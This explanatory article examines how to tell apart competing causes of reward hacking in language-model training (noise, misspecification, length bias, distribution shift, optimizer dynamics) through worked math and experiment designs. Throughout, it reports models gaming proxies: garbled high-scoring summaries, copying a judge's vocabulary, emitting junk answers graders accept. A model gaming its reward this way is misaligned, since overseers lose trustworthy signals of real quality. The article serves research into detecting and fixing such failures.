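# How to test competing causal explanations for an instance of reward hacking

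## Reward hacking and the five explanations offered for it

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning model gains reward in a way that does not serve, or even harms, what its designers meant the reward to measure. Training needs a number to maximize, and that number is nearly always a stand-in, such as a score from another model, the result of a set of software tests, or a check on the final answer to a math problem. Researchers call this stand-in the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, and usually nobody can measure it directly.

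*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case from OpenAI. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using scores from a second model that had learned from human judgments. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, and a human had summarized it in one plain sentence. A model optimized much too heavily for the score produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with "pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed the same template, including the misspellings. When people judged summaries from increasingly optimized models, quality first rose and then fell, until the score was anti-correlated with human preference.

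To account for the score's failure, Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model had limited capacity and had seen only a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. These are three separate faults. A larger reward model might fix the limited capacity, but fixing the shortage of data would take more labels, and fixing the narrow range would take labels on other kinds of summary. Later work has proposed further possible causes.

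### How a score gets into a model

The usual pipeline is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey in its current form. It starts from a language model that engineers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, this model is the starting policy. The policy writes two responses to a prompt *x*, an annotator picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict such picks. The reward model gives each response *y* a number *r(x, y)*. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference between two numbers into a probability of preference:

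$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator has a 50 percent chance of picking either one. If one response scores 1 point higher, the chance of picking it is 73 percent, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88 percent. Fitting the reward model adjusts its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding the same constant to every response's score leaves the ranking unchanged, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this to show that a reward can be numerically wrong everywhere and still do no harm.

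Reinforcement learning then changes the policy π to maximize the reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the starting one, and β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution, which we can call the favored policy:

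$$\pi_{\mathrm{fav}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here *Z(x)* makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one response scores 2 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. When β is small, even a modest scoring error can therefore have a large effect. Real algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) only approximate the favored policy, through many small updates.

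Best-of-*n* samples *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy further. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 for a thousand samples. Reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence for the same gain in reward, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

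For math and code, engineers often replace the reward model with a rule-based grader, a program that gives 1 if the final answer matches or the tests pass and 0 otherwise. According to Liu and colleagues, this changes the statistical problem from estimating a hidden reward to finding the rare responses that earn a reward. A common training algorithm in this setting is GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The grader is still a proxy because it usually ignores the intermediate steps of a solution, it can misread the format of an answer, and no set of tests covers everything a program should do.

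### Where the boundary lies

Researchers disagree on exactly what counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Hackability is therefore a property of the two rewards, whether or not any training run goes wrong.

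*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking as an event. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as a proxy that is the exact negative of the true reward.

Requiring a drop below the baseline is a demanding test, though. Wahi reports a production system in which one prompt edit raised an AI judge's approval of the system's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the judge's favored vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Nothing measured got worse, but it would be odd not to call this reward hacking. The wider definition, reward gained without serving the purpose, covers this case and is more useful for diagnosis.

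Overoptimization is a narrower term. It refers to the proxy reward continuing to rise during training or selection while the true reward stalls or falls. Tracking this pattern with human judges is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and found that the gold score rose and then declined as they optimized against the proxies.

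### Five explanations at their strongest

The misspecification explanation holds that the reward's target or form is wrong, so more data of the same kind would only reproduce the error more precisely. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Any real simplification of the true reward can therefore be hacked. For example, a household robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards only a clean attic scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. For systems that act in an environment, the 2026 survey *AI Finds A Way* separates flawed rewards from environments with missing constraints, because a designer repairs the former by rewriting the reward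 and the latter by fixing the environment, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

Estimation noise needs no wrong target at all. Suppose the score equals true quality plus a random error that averages zero. Choosing the highest score then means choosing partly for luck: among a thousand summaries of nearly equal quality, the winner will tend to be one that the reward model happened to overrate. Gao and colleagues work out how much luck. Write *X* for the gold reward and *Z* for independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold reward at a given proxy score rises with that score at the rate

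$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality. The formula never makes this share negative, so noise of this simple kind can slow improvement but not reverse it. Explaining garbled summaries that people like *less* than the starting policy's therefore requires a more complicated kind of noise or some other cause.

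Surface bias is the explanation practitioners can most easily see in the outputs. Longer answers, tidy formatting and a confident tone often accompany quality in the comparisons, so a reward model can predict annotators' choices well while relying on these features. Adding words is then an easier way to get a high score than improving the answer. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit lengthened the summary, it did so 89 percent of the time, about as often as human judges preferred the edit. When the edit shortened the summary, it did so only 63 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the humans.

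According to the distribution-shift explanation, a reward model can rank responses like those in its training data very well but fail on the responses the policy later produces. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of tidy summaries has little basis for ranking two garbled ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses would not guarantee a fix, because the reward model that best fits those responses is generally not the one that best fits the later policy's responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the mechanism explicit by dividing a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the two are correlated in the training data but not afterward, optimization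 can move probability toward responses with a high spurious part. The paper constructs a small example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

The optimizer dynamics explanation attributes reward hacking to the training algorithm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of its setting, a response's logit (the raw score from which the policy computes the response's probability) grows at a rate equal to the response's current probability times its advantage (the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average). If the average reward is 0.3, the logit of a mediocre response with reward 0.5 and probability 0.3 grows at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The logit of the best response, with reward 1 but probability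 0.01, grows at only 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. The paper proves that training can stall around such mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. This can happen even when the policy is trained on the true reward. For the same reason, giving credit for partly correct answers can hold back a policy that produces them far more often than fully correct ones.

Optimizer dynamics is a possible explanation, even though stalling is not in itself hacking, because someone who sees a score climb while quality stays flat cannot tell from the two curves whether the reward or the algorithm caused this.

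### One error in four parts

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these explanations into one, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, evaluation reduces rich human aims to a simple score, optimization pushes the policy into the resulting blind spots, and the policy and evaluator then adapt to each other. Because this account fits nearly every known case, it gives little help to someone who must decide between buying more labels and rewriting the grader.

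Treating the five explanations as rivals, with one winner per case, is no better. They are answers to different questions, and some arithmetic makes this visible. Take one response and ask how far the fitted reward model overrates it. Ackermann and colleagues define the quantities needed for most of the answer:

- $\hat r$, the reward model as fitted to the actual comparisons;
- $r^{\circ}$, the best fit that the same type of model could reach with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses;
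- $r^{*}$, the best fit that it could reach on the *current* policy's responses;
- $r_H$, the reward that the human labels express, which the model type generally cannot represent exactly.

They stop at the labels. Gao and colleagues point to a further gap, between the labels and what people actually intend, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball. So add $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, the true reward. The total error then splits into four differences:

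$$\hat r - r_{\mathrm{true}} = (\hat r - r^{\circ}) + (r^{\circ} - r^{*}) + (r^{*} - r_H) + (r_H - r_{\mathrm{true}})$$

This equation extends the definitions of Ackermann and colleagues. It holds by construction because its terms cancel, so it isn't a finding about reward models. It does require all five rewards to share a zero point and scale. The table applies it to a garbled summary with invented scores of 3.0 for the fitted model, 2.6, −0.5 and −1.5 for the next three rewards, and −2.0 for the true reward.

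| Part of the error | Difference | Size in the example | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $\hat r - r^{\circ}$ | 0.4 | More comparisons of the same kind |
| Shift | $r^{\circ} - r^{*}$ | 3.1 | Comparisons of the current policy's responses |
| Limited model class | $r^{*} - r_H$ | 1.0 | A reward model able to represent more |
| Wrong target | $r_H - r_{\mathrm{true}}$ | 0.5 | Different instructions, annotators or checks |

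Misspecification covers both of the last two rows, though statisticians often use the word for a limited model class alone. A deterministic rule-based grader isn't fitted, so its first three rows are zero and all of its error comes from a wrong target.

In practice, noise and shift are hard to separate. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so unlimited data from the starting policy would eventually include even garbled summaries, but a real dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons may include none. The fitted model's score for such a summary is then close to a guess. Under this classification, the resulting error counts as noise, although most engineers would reasonably call it shift.

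Surface bias has no row of its own because it describes the direction of an error, and any of the four parts can produce an error in that direction. For example, a reward model may score long answers too highly because they won by chance in a small sample, because they were better throughout the range that the annotators saw but worse beyond it, because the model is too simple to separate length from the information that length usually brings, or because the annotators themselves like long answers more than they should. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two different mechanisms: in one the policy leaves the training range, and in the other length merely shares a cause with quality. Length bias and distribution shift are therefore not competing explanations, since the same error can easily involve both.

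Optimizer dynamics falls outside the table altogether, because it is no error in the reward. It concerns the distance between the policy that training produced and the favored policy, the one that maximizes the proxy minus the KL penalty. With *J* for a policy's average true reward, the change that training brings about is

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{fav}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{trained}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{fav}})\big]$$

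Reward errors act through the first bracket, and the second captures the optimizer's effect. The second can be positive. For example, if the favored policy writes garbled summaries, an optimizer that never reaches that policy produces a better result.

Which reward errors matter during training also depends on the optimizer, so even a complete list of a reward model's errors does not predict what training against it will do. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong reward has a negligible effect over a limited amount of training if the starting policy almost never produces the response. A wrong reward below the policy's initial average reward is also mostly harmless, unless the response was the best one. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even speed up learning by steering the policy away from it.

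### Asking which change would have prevented it

People who ask which explanation is true usually want to know which change would have prevented the reward hacking, or how much each change would have reduced it. This question has an answer even when several explanations hold at once, as long as we specify what stays fixed. It also helps identify explanations that are true but not useful. For example, less optimization would have prevented the gymnastics summary, but it would prevent most other cases too, and the model would lose some of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

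The amounts of error attributed to different explanations need not sum to the total error. Ackermann and colleagues describe overoptimization as the result of shift under a limited model class, and both conditions are necessary. If the reward model could represent the labels' reward exactly, unlimited data on any policy's responses would lead it to the same function, and the shift row would be zero. In the invented example, unlimited comparisons of the current policy's responses would remove the 3.1 points of shift. A reward model of unlimited flexibility would remove 4.1 points, made up of the same 3.1 and the 1.0 in the row below. Adding the two effects gives 7.2 points for a 5-point error, because either repair alone would remove the shift and the sum counts it twice. A claim such as "60 percent of the problem was distribution shift" therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody says what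 else would have changed.

Stiennon and colleagues varied two of their three suspected causes. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percent, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8 percent. Those figures are for ordinary summaries, so they don't show how either change would have affected the garbled ones. To find out, one has to retrain the reward model with each change, optimize a new policy against it just as hard, and judge the resulting summaries. Gao and colleagues ran experiments of this type, using their gold model to score the results, and both more comparisons and larger reward models led to better gold scores. But the gold model's labels are correct by definition in that setup, so the experiments could not have revealed a wrong target.

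## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Watching a training run is rarely enough to diagnose it, because most of the five explanations predict that the proxy reward will rise while the true reward lags behind or falls. They predict different results when someone changes the labels, the grader, the style of the responses or the training algorithm, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

### Two errors behind the same score

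For best-of-*n*, we can calculate by hand how much of the winning score reflects real quality. Suppose each response has quality *Q*, and a reward model adds a random error *Z*, so the proxy score is *S* = *Q* + *Z*. *Q* and *Z* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, which is 1.539 for *n* = 10 and 3.241 for *n* = 1000. The proxy has variance 2, so the winner's expected score is $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, or 2.18 for *n* = 10 and 4.58 for *n* = 1000. Because quality and error have equal variance, the winner's expected quality is half its expected score, or 1.09 for *n* = 10 and 2.29 for *n* = 1000. As *n* grows, expected quality keeps rising even though the gap between it and the expected score widens.

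Now suppose that the reward model makes no random errors but likes padding. Let *L* be a padding score, again standard normal and independent of *Q*, with negative values for responses that are too terse. The proxy is *S* = *Q* + *L*. Readers dislike both padding and terseness, so the true reward is *R* = *Q* − 0.5*L*². Among responses with proxy score *s*, the padding score has mean *s*/2 and variance 1/2, which makes the average of *L*² equal to *s*²/4 + 1/2. The expected true reward at that score is

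$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2} - \frac12\left(\frac{s^2}{4}+\frac12\right) = \frac{s}{2} - \frac{s^2}{8} - \frac14$$

This rises until *s* = 2 and falls afterward, because the harm from padding grows with its square. Averaging over the winner's possible scores gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt2} - \frac{m_n^2+v_n}{4} - \frac14$$

where $v_n$ is the variance of the maximum: 1 for *n* = 1, 0.344 for *n* = 10 and 0.123 for *n* = 1000. For *n* = 10 the three terms are 1.09 − 0.68 − 0.25 = 0.16, and for *n* = 1000 they are 2.29 − 2.66 − 0.25 = −0.62.

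| *n* | Proxy score, either error | True quality, random error | True reward, padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| 1000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.62 |

The proxy scores are identical for every *n*, so nobody could tell from them which error is at work.

A second reward model helps only if its errors differ from the first model's. Under random error, a model trained on fresh labels has independent error, so its expected score for the winner is the winner's quality, 1.09 and then 2.29. The gap between the two models' scores equals the overestimate. Averaging four such models would also raise the winner's true quality at *n* = 1000 from 2.29 to 2.90. Under the padding error, a second model that rewards padding just as much gives the winner the same scores as the first, 2.18 and then 4.58, while the true reward collapses. Averaging any number of these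 models doesn't remove the preference for padding. An evaluator that scores only *Q* would also miss the fall in true reward, because its scores would be 1.09 and 2.29, exactly as under random error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran this kind of check on real reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when one of them picked the best of *n* responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its picks much lower than it did, while models from the same pretraining run still overrated them. All 25 shared some errors, such as scoring overly long summaries too highly, and combining the models did not remove these. The 25 models also learned from the same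 labels, so their disagreement doesn't measure label noise, which would take fresh comparisons to measure.

The result that quality never falls under random error assumes that the error is equally large for good and bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that normally distributed scores can produce reward hacking when the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the two are equally common. Above a score of 4, wrong answers outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1, so a large enough *n* will nearly always select a wrong answer. Error with heavier tails than the normal distribution can also cancel the gains from selection. Noise can therefore produce a curve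 that rises and then falls, and only changing the labels can settle whether it did.

### What to change, and what to expect

Each explanation implies one change that should remove the reward hacking and another that should create it where it was absent. Investigators should also decide in advance what result would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Should remove the hacking | Should create it | Would count against it |
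|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | More or cleaner labels of the same kind, or an average of reward models from fresh data | Flip some labels at random and refit the reward model | The hacking persists as labels accumulate, and reward models from fresh data overrate the same responses |
| Misspecification | Correct the target or close the loophole, then retrain | Add a known loophole to a sound grader | A policy trained on the corrected reward behaves the same way |
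| Surface bias | Remove the feature's influence on the score | Reward the feature alone, or add a bonus for it to a sound reward | Counterfactual pairs receive equal scores |
| Distribution shift | Label the current policy's own outputs and refit | Leave a range of responses out of the reward model's training data and let the policy enter it | The same number of new labels on the starting policy's outputs helps just as much |
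| Optimizer dynamics | Keep the reward and change the algorithm | Train on a reward that carries no information | Different algorithms fail in the same way at the same proxy reward |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors. If a grader that gives 1 or 0 randomly accepts wrong responses at rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ⁻, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, a difference of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. When both error rates are 20 percent, correct responses still earn more on average, but the difference is 60 percent of what it would be without errors. Noise at that level should therefore slow training but not misdirect it.

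Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both random and systematic grading errors. They trained two language models on decimal sums, which can be graded exactly, and deliberately added errors to the grading. Moderate random errors delayed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the grader also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and mostly kept doing sound arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with an invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Two other training algorithms produced similar curves, which counts against optimizer dynamics as the cause.

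In one of their experiments, the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format. This only delayed training, much as random errors do, because the model learned to avoid the format. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that the grader's errors are random.

A learned reward model needs a different test because its chance errors stay fixed while the policy trains. If a few bad labels make it overrate a garbled summary, it overrates that summary every time, and the policy can learn to produce it. The way to reproduce this effect is to corrupt the preference labels, refit the reward model, and then optimize the policy against it. Adding fresh random error to the score at every training step does not reproduce it.

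To test for misspecification, researchers can train on the same task with and without the suspected loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) did this with loopholes such as a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer. It then counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward with the loophole open and failed with the loophole closed. To close the hint loophole, it supplied a wrong hint and checked whether the model failed.

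Closing a loophole is harder when the target is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet, because the judge may misapply the rubric or the rubric may omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses two comparisons to separate these faults. In one, three stronger models graded the same responses with the same rubric to find the judge's errors. In medical training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

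To check for faults in the rubric itself, strong models were also asked to compare responses without it. Even when the policy had been trained with the strong judge, models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models without it preferred the starting one. The rubric-free models found the trained policy's responses less factually correct, relevant and concise. As in the padding example, a stronger judge that uses the same rubric inherits its omissions. However, the rubric-free models' preferences may differ from users', so this result is evidence against the rubric only to the extent that those models represent what users want.

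Surface bias can be tested most directly, by changing one feature of a response and checking whether the score moves. Changing only one feature is difficult, however. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a language model to rewrite responses, and they found that the rewrites also make other changes, such as correcting typos. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and 0.5 for clean spelling. Rewriting a negative, misspelled review as a positive one raises the score by 1.5, but rewriting a positive, misspelled review as a negative one lowers it by only 0.5. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting each response a second time, back to its original tone, and comparing the two rewrites. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so in either direction their scores differ by 1, which is the true effect of tone.

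This estimate is provably unbiased if the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction and contribute separately to the reward. Length may well violate the first condition, because lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove some. People also need to judge the same pairs, since a preference for length is a bias only insofar as it exceeds the value of the extra length.

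Counterfactual pairs show what the reward model prefers, but a researcher has to train on the feature to learn whether a policy will exploit that preference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one known bias at a time to a judge, such as a preference for certain words, a format or self-praise, and observes the training that follows. A more drastic version is to reward only the feature and leave out quality. If training on length alone reproduces most of the original rise in the proxy reward, length is enough to explain that rise.

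Labeling the current policy's outputs tests for distribution shift by giving the reward model relevant data, but the additional data also reduces noise. A control for this adds the same number of new labels on the starting policy's outputs, and only the improvement beyond that control is evidence of shift. Ackermann and colleagues avoid the problem by adding no labels. They retrain the reward model on the existing comparisons and give more weight to those whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce.

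The timing of a fall in true reward also helps identify its cause. Wahi calculates how best-of-*n* changes true reward with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. When the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, true reward falls from the start. An immediate fall therefore suggests that the error was already present near the starting policy. But a rise followed by a fall does not show that shift caused the problem. The padding example follows that pattern with no shift in the sense used here, because its reward comes from a fixed formula and not from fitting to data.

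One can test optimizer dynamics by holding the reward fixed and changing the optimization method. Best-of-*n* involves no training, so if the failure also appears there, the training algorithm isn't necessary to explain it. One can also approximate the policy that the reward favors directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does this by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt and weighting each by the exponential of its scaled proxy score. If the weighted responses are as bad as the trained policy's, the reward is at fault. If they are much better, that points to the algorithm, although a behavior too rare to appear in the sample could still emerge through many small training steps.

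Whether a reward error matters can also depend on the training algorithm. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used GRPO to train a small model on math problems, with rewards from judge models that sometimes accept junk answers such as a lone "{". To make the junk answers common enough for training to reinforce, they first mixed them into the small model's fine-tuning data. They then compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the small model exploited the judge on hard problems only, and in no pair did it do so on easy problems only.

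The likely reason is that GRPO divides the difference between each reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a response that earns the reward has a normalized advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one to do so, but 0.54 if six do. An accepted junk answer therefore has more influence on a hard problem, where few honest answers succeed. A direct test would be to rerun the experiment without the division, but Lyu and colleagues did not do this. Their hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions.

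### What a convincing test requires

Even the right intervention can give a misleading answer if the experiment around it is weak. A causal claim about reward hacking is well supported if the study behind it meets seven conditions:

1. It measures the outcome separately from the proxy. Lyu and colleagues used a hidden program that compares final answers with the reference, and it agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses. A stronger judge model is a weaker substitute, because it may share the training judge's tastes.
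2. It changes one thing at a time. When Aouad and colleagues compared clean with noisy labels, they kept the reward model's initialization, the order of the comparisons and the test responses the same.
3. It applies equal optimization pressure to the policies it compares. For best-of-*n*, researchers usually use the upper bound log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* in place of the actual KL divergence.
4. It repeats each run with several random seeds. In a single-seed experiment on code, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the peak test score *rose* from 0.892 to 0.906 when the rate of false acceptances went from 5 to 15 percent. Extra errors are unlikely to have helped, so a difference of that size is probably chance.
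5. It varies the suspected cause over several doses and finds that the effect follows. Lyu and colleagues made each junk answer 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning examples. In their main comparison, 0, 2 and 7 of 112 cases at the respective doses led to exploitation. The trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.
6. It includes off-target measures, taken on the trained policy's own responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that scores on a fixed dataset cannot distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another feature.
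7. It states a rival explanation's prediction beforehand, in a situation where the two predictions differ.

Lyu and colleagues meet the last condition unusually well. They hypothesized that a policy first exploits the junk answer with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the policy produces the answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The obvious rival hypothesis is that the policy first exploits the answer the judge accepts most often. They recorded the exposure scores before training. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the answer with the highest exposure came first every time, while the most readily accepted answer came first in only six. They then ran six more tests with two junk answers each, where one answer had higher exposure but the other was either accepted more often or produced more often. The policy exploited the higher-exposure answer first in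 all six. All of these runs trained the same small model, so larger models could behave differently.

Equal pressure is often the hardest condition to satisfy. The best-of-*n* bound on divergence can be far too high when a few responses have substantial probability. In Wahi's five-output example, the highest-scoring output starts with a probability of 0.005, so the divergence can never exceed log(1/0.005), or 5.3, but the bound for *n* = 4096 is 7.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes estimates that use the selected response's probability instead.

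Two policies with exactly the same KL divergence can still differ in their exposure to a reward's errors. In a small example from Wahi, a policy with a divergence of 0.013 has a gap of 0.40 between proxy and true reward, while another with a divergence of 0.280 has a gap of 0.15 because it moved away from the output that the proxy overrates. Comparing the whole curves of true reward against KL and against proxy reward is safer than comparing two final checkpoints.

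Comparing checkpoints after equal numbers of training steps is especially risky, because any change that slows learning will make the policy look less hacked at step 500, just as stopping earlier would. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a remedy for gaming rubrics, guards against this by also tracking the full reward on the training task. If that reward climbs as high as it does without the remedy while a separate judge's score improves, slower learning can't be the whole explanation.

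### Interactions, and fixes that work for another reason

Changing one thing at a time cannot show whether two causes depend on each other. A two-by-two design can, because it runs all four combinations of two changes. In the padding example, the two changes could be to the amount of selection and to whether the proxy rewards padding. If the proxy is *Q* alone, the winner's padding score is random, *L*² averages 1, and the true reward is $m_n$ − 0.5.

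| True reward | *n* = 10 | *n* = 1000 | Effect of more selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy rewards padding (*Q* + *L*) | 0.16 | −0.62 | −0.78 |
| Proxy ignores padding (*Q*) | 1.04 | 2.74 | +1.70 |

If the two causes acted separately, more selection would have the same effect in both rows. Instead, it does harm with the flawed proxy (−0.78) and helps without it (+1.70). The difference between these effects, −0.78 − 1.70 = −2.48, is the interaction.

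Correcting the proxy and leaving *n* at 1000 would raise the true reward by 3.36, while reducing *n* from 1000 to 10 raises it by 0.78. Someone who tried only the smaller *n* would still see an improvement, and might naturally conclude that too much optimization was the problem.

Lyu and colleagues come close to running such a design on real models. With the most easily fooled judge and hard problems, all three runs that started from a model seeded with junk answers ended in exploitation, and none of the three unseeded runs did. With a judge that almost never accepts junk, the seeded models did not exploit it. The experiment did not include an unseeded model with the robust judge, but that combination could hardly have produced more exploitation than the others. Exploitation therefore required both a judge with the flaw and a policy that produced junk answers often enough. Removing either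 one from a failing run would have prevented the failure, so an experiment that changed only one of them could make it look like the sole cause.

The size of an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Exposure is the rate at which the policy produces a junk answer multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it, so if both rates rise fourfold, the number of rewarded junk answers rises sixteenfold. That is an interaction on the raw scale, but on a logarithmic scale the two effects add and there is no interaction. It is therefore better to publish all four results than just the difference between the effects.

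A fix that works supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it would have failed under the rival diagnoses. Liu and colleagues note that a KL penalty helps stabilize training when the reward is noisy or misspecified, so its success does not show which problem was present. Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs could help with noise, shift or both, and could even correct a wrong target if the new annotators received better instructions.

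The same fix may also work for one model and do nothing for another. If the policy almost never produces the overrated responses, the error hardly matters, as Shang and colleagues showed. Correcting it may then bring no improvement, even though the same error would damage a different policy.

A failed fix does not refute a diagnosis either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one junk answer. In two of them, the rule blocked the answer that the policy had first exploited, and the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. The judge had several flaws of the same kind and the rule removed only one, so someone who checked only whether exploitation still occurred might have wrongly concluded that the judge's acceptance of junk was not to blame.

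## Best-of-n selection with clean and noisy labels

Annotators often disagree, so label noise is an obvious possible explanation when a policy's true reward falls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorize the errors in their training comparisons, and policies then exploit the resulting flaws. If label noise causes the fall, training the reward model on clean labels should prevent it.

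Researchers can test this by labeling comparisons with a gold reward model, which lets them control how many labels are wrong. Clean labels remove only part of the estimation noise, because a reward model trained on 10,000 perfectly labeled comparisons would still give somewhat different scores if it had been trained on a different 10,000. This finite-sample error shrinks with more data.

### A fall with no label noise

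In their 2022 gold-model experiment, Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold model with 6 billion. They always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so label noise can't explain the fall in gold score. The score also fell with best-of-*n*, so optimizer dynamics can't explain it either.

They summarized the best-of-*n* results with a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

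$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly further selection reduces the gain. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles the highest gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. If the peak was at 30 samples, it would move to about 46,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1000 and then tested it successfully at *n* = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they had to use a slightly different formula, *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

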